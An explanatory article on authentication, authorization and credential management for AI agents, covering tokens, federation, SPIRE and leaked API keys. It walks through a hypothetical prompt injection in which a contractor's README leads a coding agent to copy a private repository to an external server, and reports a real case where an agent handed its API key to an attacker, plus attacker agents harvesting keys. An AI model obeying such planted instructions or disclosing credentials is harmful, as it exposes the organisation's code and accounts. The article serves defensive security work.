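# Authentication and access control for AI agents, models and accelerators

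## Who is calling, for whom, and with what permission

Authentication is how a computer system establishes who or what is making a request. Authorization is the separate decision whether that caller may do what it asks. Operating systems have needed both since people first shared machines, and the vocabulary has changed little. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) defined authenticating as verifying a requester's identity, and authorizing as granting the requester access to certain information. They called an entity that receives permissions a principal, and treated it as the unit of accountability.

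An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a large language model (a system trained to continue text) and acts on the output through other software, until either the output or the program's own logic ends the task. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) class such a program as a workload, a running piece of software that can have its own identity, and explain how existing standards can authenticate and authorize it without new protocols. Their text is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, and it may still change or lapse. The American standards agency NIST treats more of these questions as unsettled. In its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues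 (2026) ask industry what would count as strong authentication for an agent and how to bind an agent's identity to that of the human who approves its actions.

### One request, from engineer to accelerator

Ingrid Moe, an engineer at the fictional company Halden, maintains `planner`, a private repository with the code for a route-planning model. On 7 October 2026 she asks the company's coding agent whether yesterday's change made the model worse. The agent runs in a container on Halden's own machines under the name `coding-agent`. To answer, it has to read the code, call a language model hosted by an outside provider, and run an evaluation on four GPUs in a cluster that several Halden teams share. A GPU is one kind of accelerator, a processor built for machine-learning computation.

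The agent first needs Moe's authority. Halden runs an authorization server, which issues access tokens. An access token is a time-limited credential that specifies what its holder may do at a particular service. Moe signs in to the authorization server and gives the agent permission to read `planner` and submit evaluation jobs. The server then gives the agent one token for the repository server and another for the cluster's scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines. The exchange follows OAuth, a family of standards for granting software limited access without sharing a password.

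The agent sends Moe's question to the model service, along with descriptions of the tools the agent can call. The model outputs text, in this case a request to read the file `eval/run.py`. The agent fetches the file from the repository server and includes it in its next message to the model. After several rounds of this loop, the model outputs a request to run the evaluation. The agent submits a job, the scheduler places it on a machine with four free GPUs, and the agent returns the results to Moe.

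On each connection along this route, the caller and the server need to verify each other's identity. Otherwise, the server may serve an impostor, or the caller may send its credentials to one.

| Connection | What the caller proves | What the receiver proves | What the receiver decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moe to the agent | She is signed in as `imoe` | It is Halden's installed agent (the platform running it vouches for this) | Whether to take instructions from her |
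| Moe to the authorization server | She is Ingrid Moe | It is `auth.halden.example` | Whether she may delegate these permissions |
| Agent to the authorization server | It is `coding-agent` | It is `auth.halden.example` | Which tokens to issue |
| Agent to the model service | It may use Halden's account | It is the provider's service | Whether the account may use this model |
| Agent to the repository server | It is `coding-agent`, acting for `imoe`, with permission `repo:read` | It is `git.halden.example` | Whether that pair may read `planner` |
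| Agent to the scheduler | It is `coding-agent`, acting for `imoe`, with permission `jobs:submit` | It is `scheduler.halden.example` | Whether the job fits the team's GPU allowance |
| Scheduler to the GPU machine | It is the cluster's scheduler | It is a machine enrolled in the cluster | Whether to start the job |

In the last row, the machine authenticates on behalf of its accelerators. A company sending secret data to them may also want hardware attestation, a report of the chip's identity and firmware signed by the chip itself.

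### The payer, the agent and the model

The call to the model service involves three identities that are easy to confuse. Halden is the customer, with an account named `halden-prod` and a monthly bill. The caller is `coding-agent`. The model is whatever the provider runs under the name given in the agent's request.

If the provider checks only an account-wide API key, a secret string that works for whoever presents it, the provider learns which customer is calling but not which program. If thirty of Halden's programs share the key, they look alike in the provider's log, and revoking the key to stop one of them stops all thirty. Halden must also trust the provider about which model produced the answer.

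The model only receives and returns text over a connection that the agent opened, and its output has no effect on the repository or the cluster until the agent acts on it. So when the repository server logs that `coding-agent` read `eval/run.py` for `imoe`, the entry contains nothing about the model whose output led to the call. The agent would have presented the same token if the provider had switched models. Kasselman and colleagues make this separation a rule, requiring that the model must never have access to the agent's credentials.

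In Saltzer and Schroeder's terms, Moe and the agent are both principals in the call to the repository. An auditor needs the agent's name in the log to tell the files it opened for Moe from those she opened herself, and needs Moe's name to tell which engineer had asked.

### Signatures, certificates and tokens

Most of the proofs in the table rest on public-key signatures. A program generates two mathematically linked keys, keeps the private one and gives out the public one. It uses the private key to compute a signature over a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature was made with that private key for that message, and the check fails if even one character has changed. A public key doesn't show who owns it, so a certificate authority signs a certificate stating that the key belongs to a name, such as `git.halden.example`, until a certain date. Callers who already trust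 the authority's key can verify the certificate. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, uses certificates to authenticate the server. In mutual TLS the client presents one too, and each side signs part of the opening exchange to show that it holds the matching private key.

That last step separates proof of possession from a bearer credential, which works for anyone who has a copy. Kasselman and colleagues describe a service writing an access token into a log file or crash dump, where an attacker finds it and uses it to start a new transaction with different details. With proof of possession, the caller must produce a fresh signature each time using a private key that never leaves the caller, so a copied token is useless on its own. According to the same draft, static API keys are the worst kind of bearer credential because they also convey no identity, tend to live long and are hard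 to replace.

Access tokens often take a format that Jones (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, specified. Such a token has three parts with full stops between them: a header naming the signature algorithm, a set of statements called claims, and the signature over both. Once decoded, the claims in the token that `coding-agent` sends to the scheduler look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "auth.halden.example",
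  "sub": "imoe",
  "client_id": "coding-agent",
  "aud": "scheduler.halden.example",
  "scope": "jobs:submit",
  "iat": 1791363600,
  "exp": 1791364200,
  "jti": "job-token-7f3c0192"
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is the authorization server, the subject (`sub`) is the engineer, and `client_id` identifies the agent acting for her. The audience (`aud`) is the one service for which the token is valid, and the scope is the permission it carries. The issue and expiry times (`iat` and `exp`) are in seconds from the start of 1970. They are 600 seconds apart here, so the token is valid from 09:00 to 09:10 UTC. The `jti` value identifies this token, which lets a server detect a second use. In real deployments, the issuer and audience are usually full web addresses.

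When the scheduler receives the token, it verifies the signature with the authorization server's public key, confirms the issuer, and checks that the audience includes its own name. Jones requires a server to reject a token if the audience does not include that server, so the repository server would reject this one even though the signature is genuine. The scheduler also compares the expiry time with its clock, allowing perhaps a few minutes' leeway. These checks establish who is calling and for whom. The scheduler then uses the scope, the two identities and the team's GPU allowance to decide whether the job may run. If the agent tried to delete another team's job, the scheduler would refuse, even though it had verified the identities of both the agent and the engineer.

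The basic format is looser than this example suggests, because Jones makes all the standard claims optional and permits tokens with no signature. For access tokens, the IETF's *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* makes issuer, subject, audience and expiry compulsory. A late draft of that profile, Bertocci's *OAuth 2.0 Access Token JWT Profile* (2021), rules out unsigned tokens and recommends public-key signatures. Jones's worked example instead uses a code computed from a secret that the issuer and checker share. If Halden used such codes with one secret for all its services, the repository server could forge tokens for the scheduler.

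A signature stops anyone from altering the token but not from copying it, and none of the claims above ties the token to a key the agent holds. So anyone who obtains the token can submit jobs as `coding-agent` on Moe's behalf until 09:10.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Least privilege is one of the eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial. Every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Their main reasons were that this limits the damage an accident or error can do, and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone has misused a permission. Moe can change code in dozens of repositories, but the agent's token only lets it read one, because that is all her question requires. The principle is harder to apply when nobody can list the required actions in advance, a problem that Booth and colleagues put to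 their readers as an open question about agents.

Least privilege does not solve a second problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates it with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler collected usage statistics in a file there, (SYSX)STAT, so the staff gave it a licence to write files in that directory. Users could choose a file to receive debugging output. One user chose (SYSX)BILL, which held the company's billing information. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and the billing information was lost.

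The compiler ran with authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and Hardy traced the fault to its having no way to specify which one applied to a given write. No impersonation was involved. Checking file names would not have solved the problem, because it would have blocked legitimate output and SYSX held other sensitive files besides BILL. A new system call let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but other programs turned out to need more than two. A narrower licence covering only STAT would have protected the billing file, but a user could still have named STAT and destroyed the statistics.

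Hardy's remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object it names. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without permission to write to BILL would have no capability for that file to supply.

Language models bring the problem back and make it harder to fix. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in text that a model will process as data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's CV-scoring model to approve it for interview. SQL injection inserts commands into a database through an input field, and programmers can prevent it because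 a database can keep commands and data strictly apart. Current language models enforce no such boundary inside a prompt; they predict what text comes next from all the text so far. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent the attack, and warns against filters for known phrases, since an attacker can always reword an instruction.

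Suppose `planner` includes a README file from an outside contractor, with an instruction that every evaluation must begin by copying the repository to an external server for a licence check. The agent passes the file to the model, which outputs a request for a job whose first command makes that copy, and the agent submits the request. The scheduler finds a genuine signature, the right issuer and audience, an unexpired token, the scope `jobs:submit` and enough GPU allowance, so it starts the job. If the cluster's machines can reach the internet, Halden's private code leaves the company on the instructions of someone with no account on the cluster. Every identity check gave the correct result. Proof of possession would not have helped, because the real agent made the call with its own key.

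Halden's separate tokens for the repository and the scheduler partly implement Hardy's remedy. They prevent a permission to read files from being used to start jobs, but they do not help here. Tymshare's compiler had a fixed purpose for each write and lacked a way to state it, whereas the agent takes its purposes from model output, which depends on everything in the prompt, including the contractor's README.

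The remaining defense is to limit what a misled agent can do, using controls that do not rely on a language model. David C relays a rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. In Moe's case, the agent would lose the right to submit jobs as soon as it had read the contractor's file. That would stop the theft, but also the evaluation she asked for, unless she or some fixed rule approved the job first.

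## Finding and replacing static API keys

Suppose `coding-agent` still calls the model service with the account-wide key for `halden-prod`, which it shares with twenty-nine other Halden programs. Every program needs a copy, so developers paste the key into configuration files, container images and build systems, where a thief may find it.

### How keys are lost

The most cited count of leaked keys comes from GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting them. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (GitGuardian, 2026) reports 28.65 million new secrets in public commits (saved changes to code) on the hosting site GitHub during 2025, 34% more than the year before. A secret here is any string that can grant access, such as an API key, a password or a private key. Secrets for AI services numbered 1,275,105, up 81%.

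GitGuardian's detectors identify keys by the fixed prefixes, patterns and checksums that many providers build into them. A machine-learning classifier uses context to identify passwords and other strings with no set format. For detectors prone to false alarms, the company counts a secret only if it judges the first occurrence valid. It also reran its current filter on commits back to 2021 so that changes in filtering would not distort the trend. But it added 105 detectors in 2025, many for AI services, so some of the 81% may be keys it would previously have classified as generic.

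A detected string may also no longer work. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for connecting AI applications to external tools and data, and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. When it retested the credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022, over 64% still worked in January 2026.

MCP made storing keys in files more common. An MCP server is a small program that gives an agent access to an outside service, and it needs a credential to do so. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) found that most servers take a long-lived key from the command line or an environment variable (a setting that the operating system passes to a program), often through a configuration file. The official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab did this. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) reported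 that 53% of servers relied on static keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% on OAuth.

The exact percentages may be wrong. Skverer collected 5,205 repositories and had a language model classify their README files, without examining the code or any running server. About 30% of the repositories turned out not to be real MCP servers, which leaves fewer than 4,000, and the model could not identify which credential 26.4% of servers used. Skverer also works for Astrix, a security vendor that released a tool for the problem in the same post. Even so, the finding that static keys far outnumber OAuth probably holds.

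A theft at METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, shows how little an attacker needs. METR (2026) disclosed in August that one of its researchers had been running agents in March on a personal EC2 instance, a virtual machine rented from Amazon. The instance hosted a "vibe-coded" web application, meaning that an AI model had written it with little human review. The application required a Google login, but the login check failed open, which means that a fault silently disabled it and let everyone in. A safer design would have shut everyone out. METR suspects that the attacker found the site by searching public logs of new certificates for names that suggested language models or agents.

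The attacker then asked an agent for its API key, and the agent supplied it. Kasselman and colleagues' rule that a model must never have access to the agent's credentials is meant to prevent this. The attacker also installed an SSH key, which allows remote login, and over three weeks used model credits worth about $600,000. The model's developer had granted the credits for free, so METR lost no money but also received no bill that could have alerted its staff. The staff were also used to heavy traffic and spurious errors from their own evaluations.

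By autumn attackers had automated the search for API keys. Moses, writing on the AWS Security Blog, described requests that AI agents sent to Amazon's decoy servers between 3 October and 5 November 2026. The agents used ARTEX, an open-source framework for testing a system's defences by attacking it, and their requests included their working memory. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, the agents looked for exposed AI applications, extracted their keys, tested them and pooled those that worked. They used the pooled keys to fund the model calls needed to harvest more. The records named hundreds of targets, but Amazon warned that the agents had not necessarily breached them all. Much of the evidence is the agents' description of their own work, which Amazon could not fully verify.

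Other thieves sell the access they steal. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026) reports findings by Google's security researchers on Jet Night, a service that offers unlimited model access for about $60 a month. One of its suppliers used a victim's keys to make more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, at a cost of nearly $1 million. Another group tested stolen keys with requests too small to set off an alert. The blogger hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, left decoy Amazon credentials on web servers. Six machines took 53 of them in six days and tried them on Amazon's model service within ten seconds of each theft. Because thieves can act this quickly, deleting a leaked key from a repository is not enough, and the owner has to revoke it.

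### From inventory to deletion

Halden's security team begins by listing the keys that each provider's console shows as active and, separately, the keys that a scan finds inside the company. A key that appears only on the console list is in use somewhere the scan didn't reach. A key that appears only on the scan list may belong to an account that nobody manages.

The scan has to cover internal repositories, workplace tools and individual machines as well as public code. GitGuardian found secrets in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. About 28% of the internal incidents it recorded were entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira. In data that a piece of malware had harvested from 6,943 computers, GitGuardian found each working secret in about eight places on the same machine.

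For every key, the team records an owner, the programs that use it, what it can reach and when someone last used it. It then decides whether to delete the key, replace it with federation, or keep it under restrictions. Federation means that a program exchanges proof of identity from its own platform for a short-lived credential. Three of Halden's entries look like this:

| Key | Where the scan finds it | What uses it | Decision |
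|---|---|---|---|
| `demo-2024` | An old commit in `planner` | Nothing since March 2025 | Delete |
| `halden-prod` | The settings of thirty programs | `coding-agent` and 29 others | Replace with federation, one program at a time |
| `roads-api` | The agent's MCP configuration file | Road-data lookups from a supplier that accepts only keys | Restrict: a new key for this agent alone, in a vault, valid for 90 days and only from Halden's network |

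The third decision follows Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025*, which advises using API keys only where nothing stronger exists. Even then, each agent should have its own key, with an enforced expiry date, and the key should be kept in a vault (a server that releases secrets to authorised programs). A vault removes the copies on disk, but the program still receives the key. Skverer's tool fetches a key from a vault and passes it to the MCP server as an environment variable, and he concedes that this doesn't narrow the key's permissions or shorten its life.

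If a key has already leaked, Halden revokes it immediately and accepts that some programs will stop. Otherwise, the team sets up the new credential while the old one still works, moves the programs across, watches the provider's log until nothing uses the old key, and then deletes it. Without this overlap, replacing `halden-prod` would mean changing thirty programs at the same moment. According to GitGuardian, leaked keys stay valid because teams that cannot replace a key without breaking something tend to leave it alone.

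Anthropic's guide to replacing Claude API keys, *Workload Identity Federation*, explains that when a key and federation are both configured, its client library uses the key in the variable `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY`. A team could therefore configure federation correctly, see every call succeed, and still be using the old key. To prevent this, the guide tells administrators to run `ant auth status` to see which credential is in use, remove the variable everywhere, and check again before deleting the key. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, instead gives federation priority as soon as either of its two required settings is present.

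Halden then has to keep new keys from appearing. It scans each commit on the developer's machine before it reaches a shared server, and keeps MCP configuration files out of version control. It also limits who may create keys in the provider's console, which is the easiest way to get a new one. GitHub's filter blocks many known key formats but is slow to cover new providers, and GitGuardian cites this lag as background to the 113,000 DeepSeek keys it found in 2025. Coding assistants also contribute to leaks. That year, 3.2% of commits written with Claude Code's help contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits, although by December the rate for Claude Code had fallen to about the rate for human developers.

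### Workload identity federation

Halden runs `coding-agent` on Kubernetes, an open-source system for managing containers. Kubernetes already gives each container a signed token that identifies it. If the model provider can verify that token, Halden doesn't need to store any secret from the provider.

Using Anthropic's version as the example, an administrator first registers Halden's Kubernetes cluster as an issuer, a source of identity tokens that Anthropic will trust. The cluster is unreachable from the internet, so the administrator uploads its public keys, and must upload new ones whenever the cluster changes them. The administrator next creates a service account, a non-human identity inside Halden's Anthropic organisation, and names it `coding-agent`. Finally, a federation rule connects the two, by specifying which tokens from that issuer may act as that account. The token from Kubernetes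 contains these claims, among others:

```
{
  "iss": "https://k8s.halden.example",
  "sub": "system:serviceaccount:agents:coding-agent",
  "aud": "https://api.anthropic.com",
  "iat": 1791363600,
  "exp": 1791364200,
  "jti": "platform-token-51d8"
}
```

When the agent needs to call the model, the exchange runs as follows:

1. Kubernetes writes the token to a file in the agent's container. The token is valid from 09:00 to 09:10, and Kubernetes replaces it before it expires.
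2. At 09:06 Anthropic's client library reads the file and sends the token to Anthropic, along with the identifiers of the rule, the organisation and the service account.
3. Anthropic checks the signature against the uploaded keys, compares the issuer and the times, and confirms that nobody has exchanged this token before. It then compares the subject and audience with the rule. Every failed check produces the same error message, so that a caller cannot probe the rule by trial and error.
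4. Anthropic returns an access token. Its lifetime is the one set in the rule, here ten minutes, or twice the time left on the Kubernetes token, whichever is shorter. Four minutes remain, so the new token lasts eight minutes, until 09:14.
5. The agent sends the access token with each model call. At 09:12 the library repeats the exchange with a fresh Kubernetes token.

`coding-agent` now appears in the provider's log, and Halden can cut off this agent alone. The access token is still a bearer credential, though, so a stolen copy works until 09:14. An attacker who controls the container can keep access after that, because the platform will keep supplying the container with new identity tokens.

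Anthropic warns that federation is only as strong as the system that signs the tokens. Most of the attackers in the thefts that Google's researchers investigated got in with a stolen cloud credential, such as a service account key. If such a credential lets its holder request identity tokens, a thief can use federation to access the models. Halden would therefore also have to replace the static keys to its own platform.

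An overly broad rule for accepting identity tokens can be as dangerous as a stolen key. GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs, also issues these tokens, and OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* shows a rule that accepts any token whose subject begins with `repo:my-org/my-repo:`. Anthropic's *Use WIF with GitHub Actions* explains that a job run on a pull request (a proposed change) has a subject with the same beginning. On its own, the rule would let code that nobody has approved yet access the model. OpenAI's example prevents this by also requiring the job to run on the main branch.

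### What the providers let a customer restrict

Anthropic and OpenAI have built similar systems with different controls. The details below come from the two federation guides and from Anthropic's *WIF reference*.

| Control | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted proof | A signed token from AWS, Google Cloud, Kubernetes, GitHub Actions or another standard issuer | A signed token from a similar range of issuers, or a client certificate |
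| Mutual TLS | Not part of the exchange | Required with certificates, both for the exchange and for the model calls that follow |
| Boundary | A service account within a workspace | A service account within a project |
| Narrower permissions | A scope for model calls only, but none finer by resource or by read and write | Optional permissions on each mapping, within those of the service account |
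| Expiry | One minute to 24 hours, one hour by default | Short-lived, with the expiry time in each response |
| Network restriction in the rule | None | None |
| Spending cap in the rule | None; the workspace's quota and rate limits apply | None |

Anthropic's default scope gives a token the same access as a workspace API key, including files and other stored resources. Halden's agent only calls models, so its rule should use the narrower `workspace:inference` scope. OpenAI's certificate option protects against a copied token, because the caller must send an accepted client certificate with the token on each model call.

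Federation is spreading to other services. CrewAI, which hosts agents for other companies, documents how to exchange its tokens for access to Google's Vertex AI without storing a Google key. OpenRouter's *Workload Identity Federation* describes a similar exchange for OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many developers, but the company offers it only to organisations that request it.

Neither rule can limit network addresses or spending, but Halden could do both by routing every model call through its own gateway, which would check the caller's address and refuse calls once a program had used up its budget. But the gateway would then hold access for all thirty programs, and Amazon's captured records show that attackers look for such targets. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* reports that the attackers' agents prioritized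 gateways that store keys for several providers, and tried to get in through default administrator passwords and unfinished installations.

A stolen key can do more damage when its use isn't limited. The same article describes a case Cloudflare investigated, in which attackers used a stolen token with no address restriction or rate limit to make about 400 requests for database dumps within an hour. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) reports that a small Mexican company was billed $82,314 for roughly two days' use of a stolen Google key. The company normally spent about $180 a month on AI.

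### The same restrictions at METR

Federation would have made the biggest difference in the METR theft. METR has not named the provider, but OpenAI, for example, accepts identity tokens that Amazon issues to customers' workloads. With federation, the agent would have had no long-lived key to reveal. METR's administrators would also have had to approve the researcher's personal Amazon account first, which might well have ended the project. If they had approved it, the attacker could still have used the SSH login to request new tokens from the machine until METR shut the machine down.

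With mutual TLS, the attacker would have needed the certificate's private key as well as the API key, but with a login on the machine could probably have copied it from an ordinary file. A network restriction would have blocked calls from the attacker's own computers, though not calls relayed through the instance. Like federation, it would also have revealed the problem earlier, because a key restricted to METR's network would have failed on a personal machine.

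The stolen key worked only for METR's public models, and METR holds the keys to unreleased models behind separate barriers, so the theft was costly but did not expose those models. Restricting the key to model calls would not have helped, since the attacker wanted only model calls. A seven-day expiry would have cut three weeks of use to one at most, unless the researcher had put the next key on the same compromised machine.

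A spending cap is the only restriction that works even if the attacker has every credential. The theft averaged about $28,600 a day over three weeks. A daily cap of $5,000 would have limited the total to about $105,000, and someone would have investigated the first time METR hit the cap for no apparent reason. But the provider offered no cap on keys of that kind. An evaluation group also has legitimate peaks in spending, and a low cap would cut off a large test halfway through. Halden's agent is easier to limit. If it normally spends $40 a day, Halden can set an alert at $80 and a cap at $200, provided the agent has its own budget.

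METR has since added spending alerts where it can and tightened its policy on putting credentials on machines it doesn't own. It also requires a security review before a researcher makes an application public.

### Verifying the customer

These measures keep outsiders from using a customer's account. Whether the customer should have access to a particular model is a separate decision, and most models are open to nearly anyone who pays. Some models could do more harm if misused, such as versions with their safeguards switched off. In describing its own security, METR lists credentials for these models as sensitive, along with those for unreleased models and models under government access restrictions. METR also notes a growing middle category of models with know-your-customer rules, a banking term for verifying a customer's identity before serving them.

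A developer can verify an organisation by checking its registration and who is responsible for the account. It can verify a person, usually by checking an identity document and a live picture of their face. It can also run an approved-user programme, which admits selected people for a stated purpose. METR's own work is an example, since developers sometimes give it unreleased models to test. Such checks deter casual misuse and let a developer ban a person who would otherwise return under a new account name.

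Identity checks do nothing about a stolen credential, which carries the approval of its original holder. A buyer on Jet Night never has to pass one. In May 2026 METR learned that attackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to obtain frontier models. They tried passwords, requested OAuth tokens, probed new services and sent deceptive messages to staff. A developer that approves METR therefore depends on the security of METR's logins as much as on its reputation.

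METR describes its practice in a separate document, current to February 2026. METR permits only FIDO2 logins, in which a device or security key signs a challenge tied to the website's address, so a signature collected by a fake login page doesn't work on the real one. Most services also accept logins only from devices METR has approved. To reach a model, a researcher signs in to a private network, and a proxy checks a token on every request. Only the people working on a model's evaluation can run the model or see its output.

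A login check cannot protect a session that has already begun. One group that Google's researchers followed used a fake portal to trick visitors into pasting data that contained an active access token, which let the attackers bypass both passwords and the second login step. The March theft of a METR key also bypassed these controls, because the key was on a personal machine and METR had deliberately kept its rules lighter for public models. METR has had problems with its stricter tier too. In May it found that some output from sensitive models had been mistakenly stored in a database for less sensitive material, where a bug could have exposed it.

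Identity checks can harm people who have done nothing wrong. The developer, or a contractor, ends up holding copies of passports and faces, which their owners cannot replace after a breach as they would a key. It can also link a person's legal name to everything they ask a model, which may deter a journalist or a researcher working on a sensitive subject. People without an accepted document lose access, and small groups that cannot show an established business may lose it too. Criminals can also try to cheat the checks. Cybernews reports that another campaign using ARTEX aimed to defeat them at cryptocurrency exchanges by inserting deepfakes into live video.

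The case for verification is strongest when a model could do serious damage and only a few people need it, such as a version without safeguards. The developer can then examine each applicant and require phishing-resistant logins and approved devices. For ordinary models, the same requirements would burden millions of users and wouldn't stop thieves from using other people's keys. Halden's agent calls a public model, so the company would gain more security from deleting `halden-prod` than from having the provider verify Moe's identity.

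## Issuing each agent its own identity

With federation, `coding-agent` can exchange a Kubernetes token for access to the model service, so Halden no longer stores a key for it. The repository server and the scheduler also need to identify the agent, and some of Halden's machines don't run Kubernetes. Giving every program a password for a central identity service would require a way to identify each program before delivering its password, which engineers call the "secret zero" problem. The usual solution relies on the platform that starts the program. The platform already has a record of the program's machine, account and image (the packaged files a container starts from), so it can confirm the program's identity without giving it a secret first.

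### How SPIRE identifies a program

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for naming workloads and giving them credentials. SPIRE is open-source software that implements it. A SPIFFE ID looks like a web address, such as `spiffe://halden.example/agents/coding-agent` for Halden's agent. The first part, `halden.example`, names the trust domain, a set of systems whose credentials come from the same authority, and Halden chooses the rest of the ID.

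SPIRE consists of a central server that signs credentials and a helper program on each machine that hands them out. SPIRE's documentation calls the helper an agent, although it has nothing to do with AI. "Node agent" is clearer, since a node is one machine in a cluster. Before any program can receive an identity, an administrator registers it:

```
SPIFFE ID:  spiffe://halden.example/agents/coding-agent
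Parent ID:  spiffe://halden.example/nodes/agent-pool
Selectors:  k8s:ns:agents
            k8s:sa:coding-agent
            k8s:container-image:registry.halden.example/coding-agent@sha256:4b1f...
Lifetime:   3600 seconds
```

The parent ID limits the entry to a group of machines that Halden has set aside for agents. Each selector is a fact about the program that the node agent can check. To match this entry, the program must run in the Kubernetes namespace `agents` (a named division of the cluster), run under the service account `coding-agent`, and come from an image with a particular digest (a fingerprint computed from the image's contents).

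On the morning of Moe's question, the process runs as follows:

1. At 08:40 a new machine joins the cluster. Its node agent sends the SPIRE server a token signed by Kubernetes, and the server asks Kubernetes to confirm it. The server then gives the node agent a certificate of its own. This is node attestation. On a rented Amazon machine, the evidence could be a document signed by Amazon that identifies the machine.
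2. The server sends the node agent the registration entries for programs that may run on that machine.
3. At 09:00 a copy of `coding-agent` starts. It connects to the node agent through a local socket, a channel between programs on one machine, and asks for an identity. It sends no password and doesn't give its name.
4. The operating system tells the node agent which process opened the connection. The node agent finds the container that the process belongs to, and asks Kubernetes for its namespace, service account and image. This is workload attestation.
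5. The three facts match the entry. The node agent generates a key pair, has the server sign a certificate containing the SPIFFE ID and the public key, and gives the program the certificate and the private key. It also supplies the authority's certificates, which the program needs to verify other workloads. (SPIRE often prepares certificates in advance to save time.)
6. The certificate is valid until 10:00. At about 09:30 the node agent obtains a replacement with a new key and sends it to the program, and it keeps doing so until the container stops.

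SPIRE can also issue a signed token, called a JWT-SVID, for services that do not accept client certificates. Kasselman and colleagues classify these tokens as short-lived bearer credentials. Halden therefore uses certificates wherever the receiving service accepts them.

The selectors determine how much the certificate proves. If Halden left out the image digest, any program started under the `coding-agent` service account would receive the agent's identity. The digest fixes the files in the container but not the settings passed to it at startup, so a person allowed to start containers in the `agents` namespace could run the genuine image with different instructions and still get the certificate. An attacker with full control of the machine could deceive the node agent or copy the keys of every program there. Attestation also can't detect prompt injection, because a copy of `coding-agent`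 that has read the contractor's malicious README still has the right namespace, account and image.

### The AIMS draft

Kasselman and colleagues use SPIFFE as the most established example in a broader framework, the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). AIMS is a conceptual model of the functions an organisation needs, which can be split across several products. From the bottom up, its layers are identifiers, credentials, credential issuance, authentication, authorization and monitoring. Policy and compliance apply to every layer.

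In September 2026 the IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) adopted Kasselman and colleagues' individual draft as a working-group document, `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`. The rules below come from the individual draft's July revision. The working-group document is still a draft, and the group can change any of them.

AIMS treats an agent as a workload and requires it to have exactly one WIMSE identifier, which may be a SPIFFE ID. The identifier must be unique within its trust domain and stay the same for as long as the workload identity exists, because permissions and audit records refer to it. Anyone could type the identifier into a request, so the agent must also hold a credential that cryptographically binds it to the identifier. Halden's SPIRE certificate meets this requirement.

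Every credential must have an expiry time and should be short-lived. When issuing one, the issuer can also check the agent and its surroundings, which the draft calls posture assessment. The evidence can include the software's origin, its configuration, where it is running and reports from security hardware. This evidence can affect both the identifier and the credential's lifetime. For example, Halden could issue one-hour certificates on its own machines and ten-minute ones on rented machines. The draft doesn't require any particular check, so two companies could both follow AIMS but issue certificates that offer very different assurance.

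SPIRE does not enforce the rule of one identifier, so a program that matches several registration entries can receive several identities. Suppose Halden has an old entry whose only selector is `k8s:ns:agents`. `coding-agent` would match that entry too, and might present either identity to the repository server. Halden has to look for overlapping entries before relying on its logs.

### What counts as one agent

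Requiring one identifier per agent leaves open what counts as one agent. Halden has a production deployment of three running copies, and a separate deployment for testing new versions. It could assign identities in any of these ways:

| One identity for each | Path after `halden.example` | What the repository log distinguishes | What blocking the identity stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | `/agents/coding-agent`, in production and testing | The coding agent from other programs | Every copy everywhere |
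| Deployment | `/agents/coding-agent` and `/test/coding-agent` | Production from testing | The three production copies, or the test deployment |
| Running copy | `/agents/coding-agent/copy-2` | One container from another | One container |
| Task | `/agents/coding-agent/task-8841` | One request from another | One request |

A single identity for the whole product is hard to justify. An untested version would have the same access as the production one, and blocking that identity after a fault would leave every engineer without the agent.

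The choice between one identity per deployment and one per running copy is closer. Suppose copy 2 follows the instruction in the contractor's README. If all three copies share an identity, the repository log contains `coding-agent` and `imoe`, but the security team can't tell from it which container to preserve for investigation. Blocking the shared identity also stops the two healthy copies. With separate identities, the team can find copy 2 in the log and block it alone.

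That precision helps most when an attacker has taken over one container. It helps less when the problem comes from something every copy shares, such as a faulty image or the README, because the next copy that reads the README can make the same mistake. Kubernetes also replaces stopped containers automatically, and the replacement would have a new identity that no one had blocked. The team would need to block the whole deployment or remove the file.

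Blocking an agent also takes two steps: deleting its SPIRE entry, which prevents renewal, and making the repository server and the scheduler refuse its identity. Without the second step, a certificate issued at 09:30 still works until 10:30.

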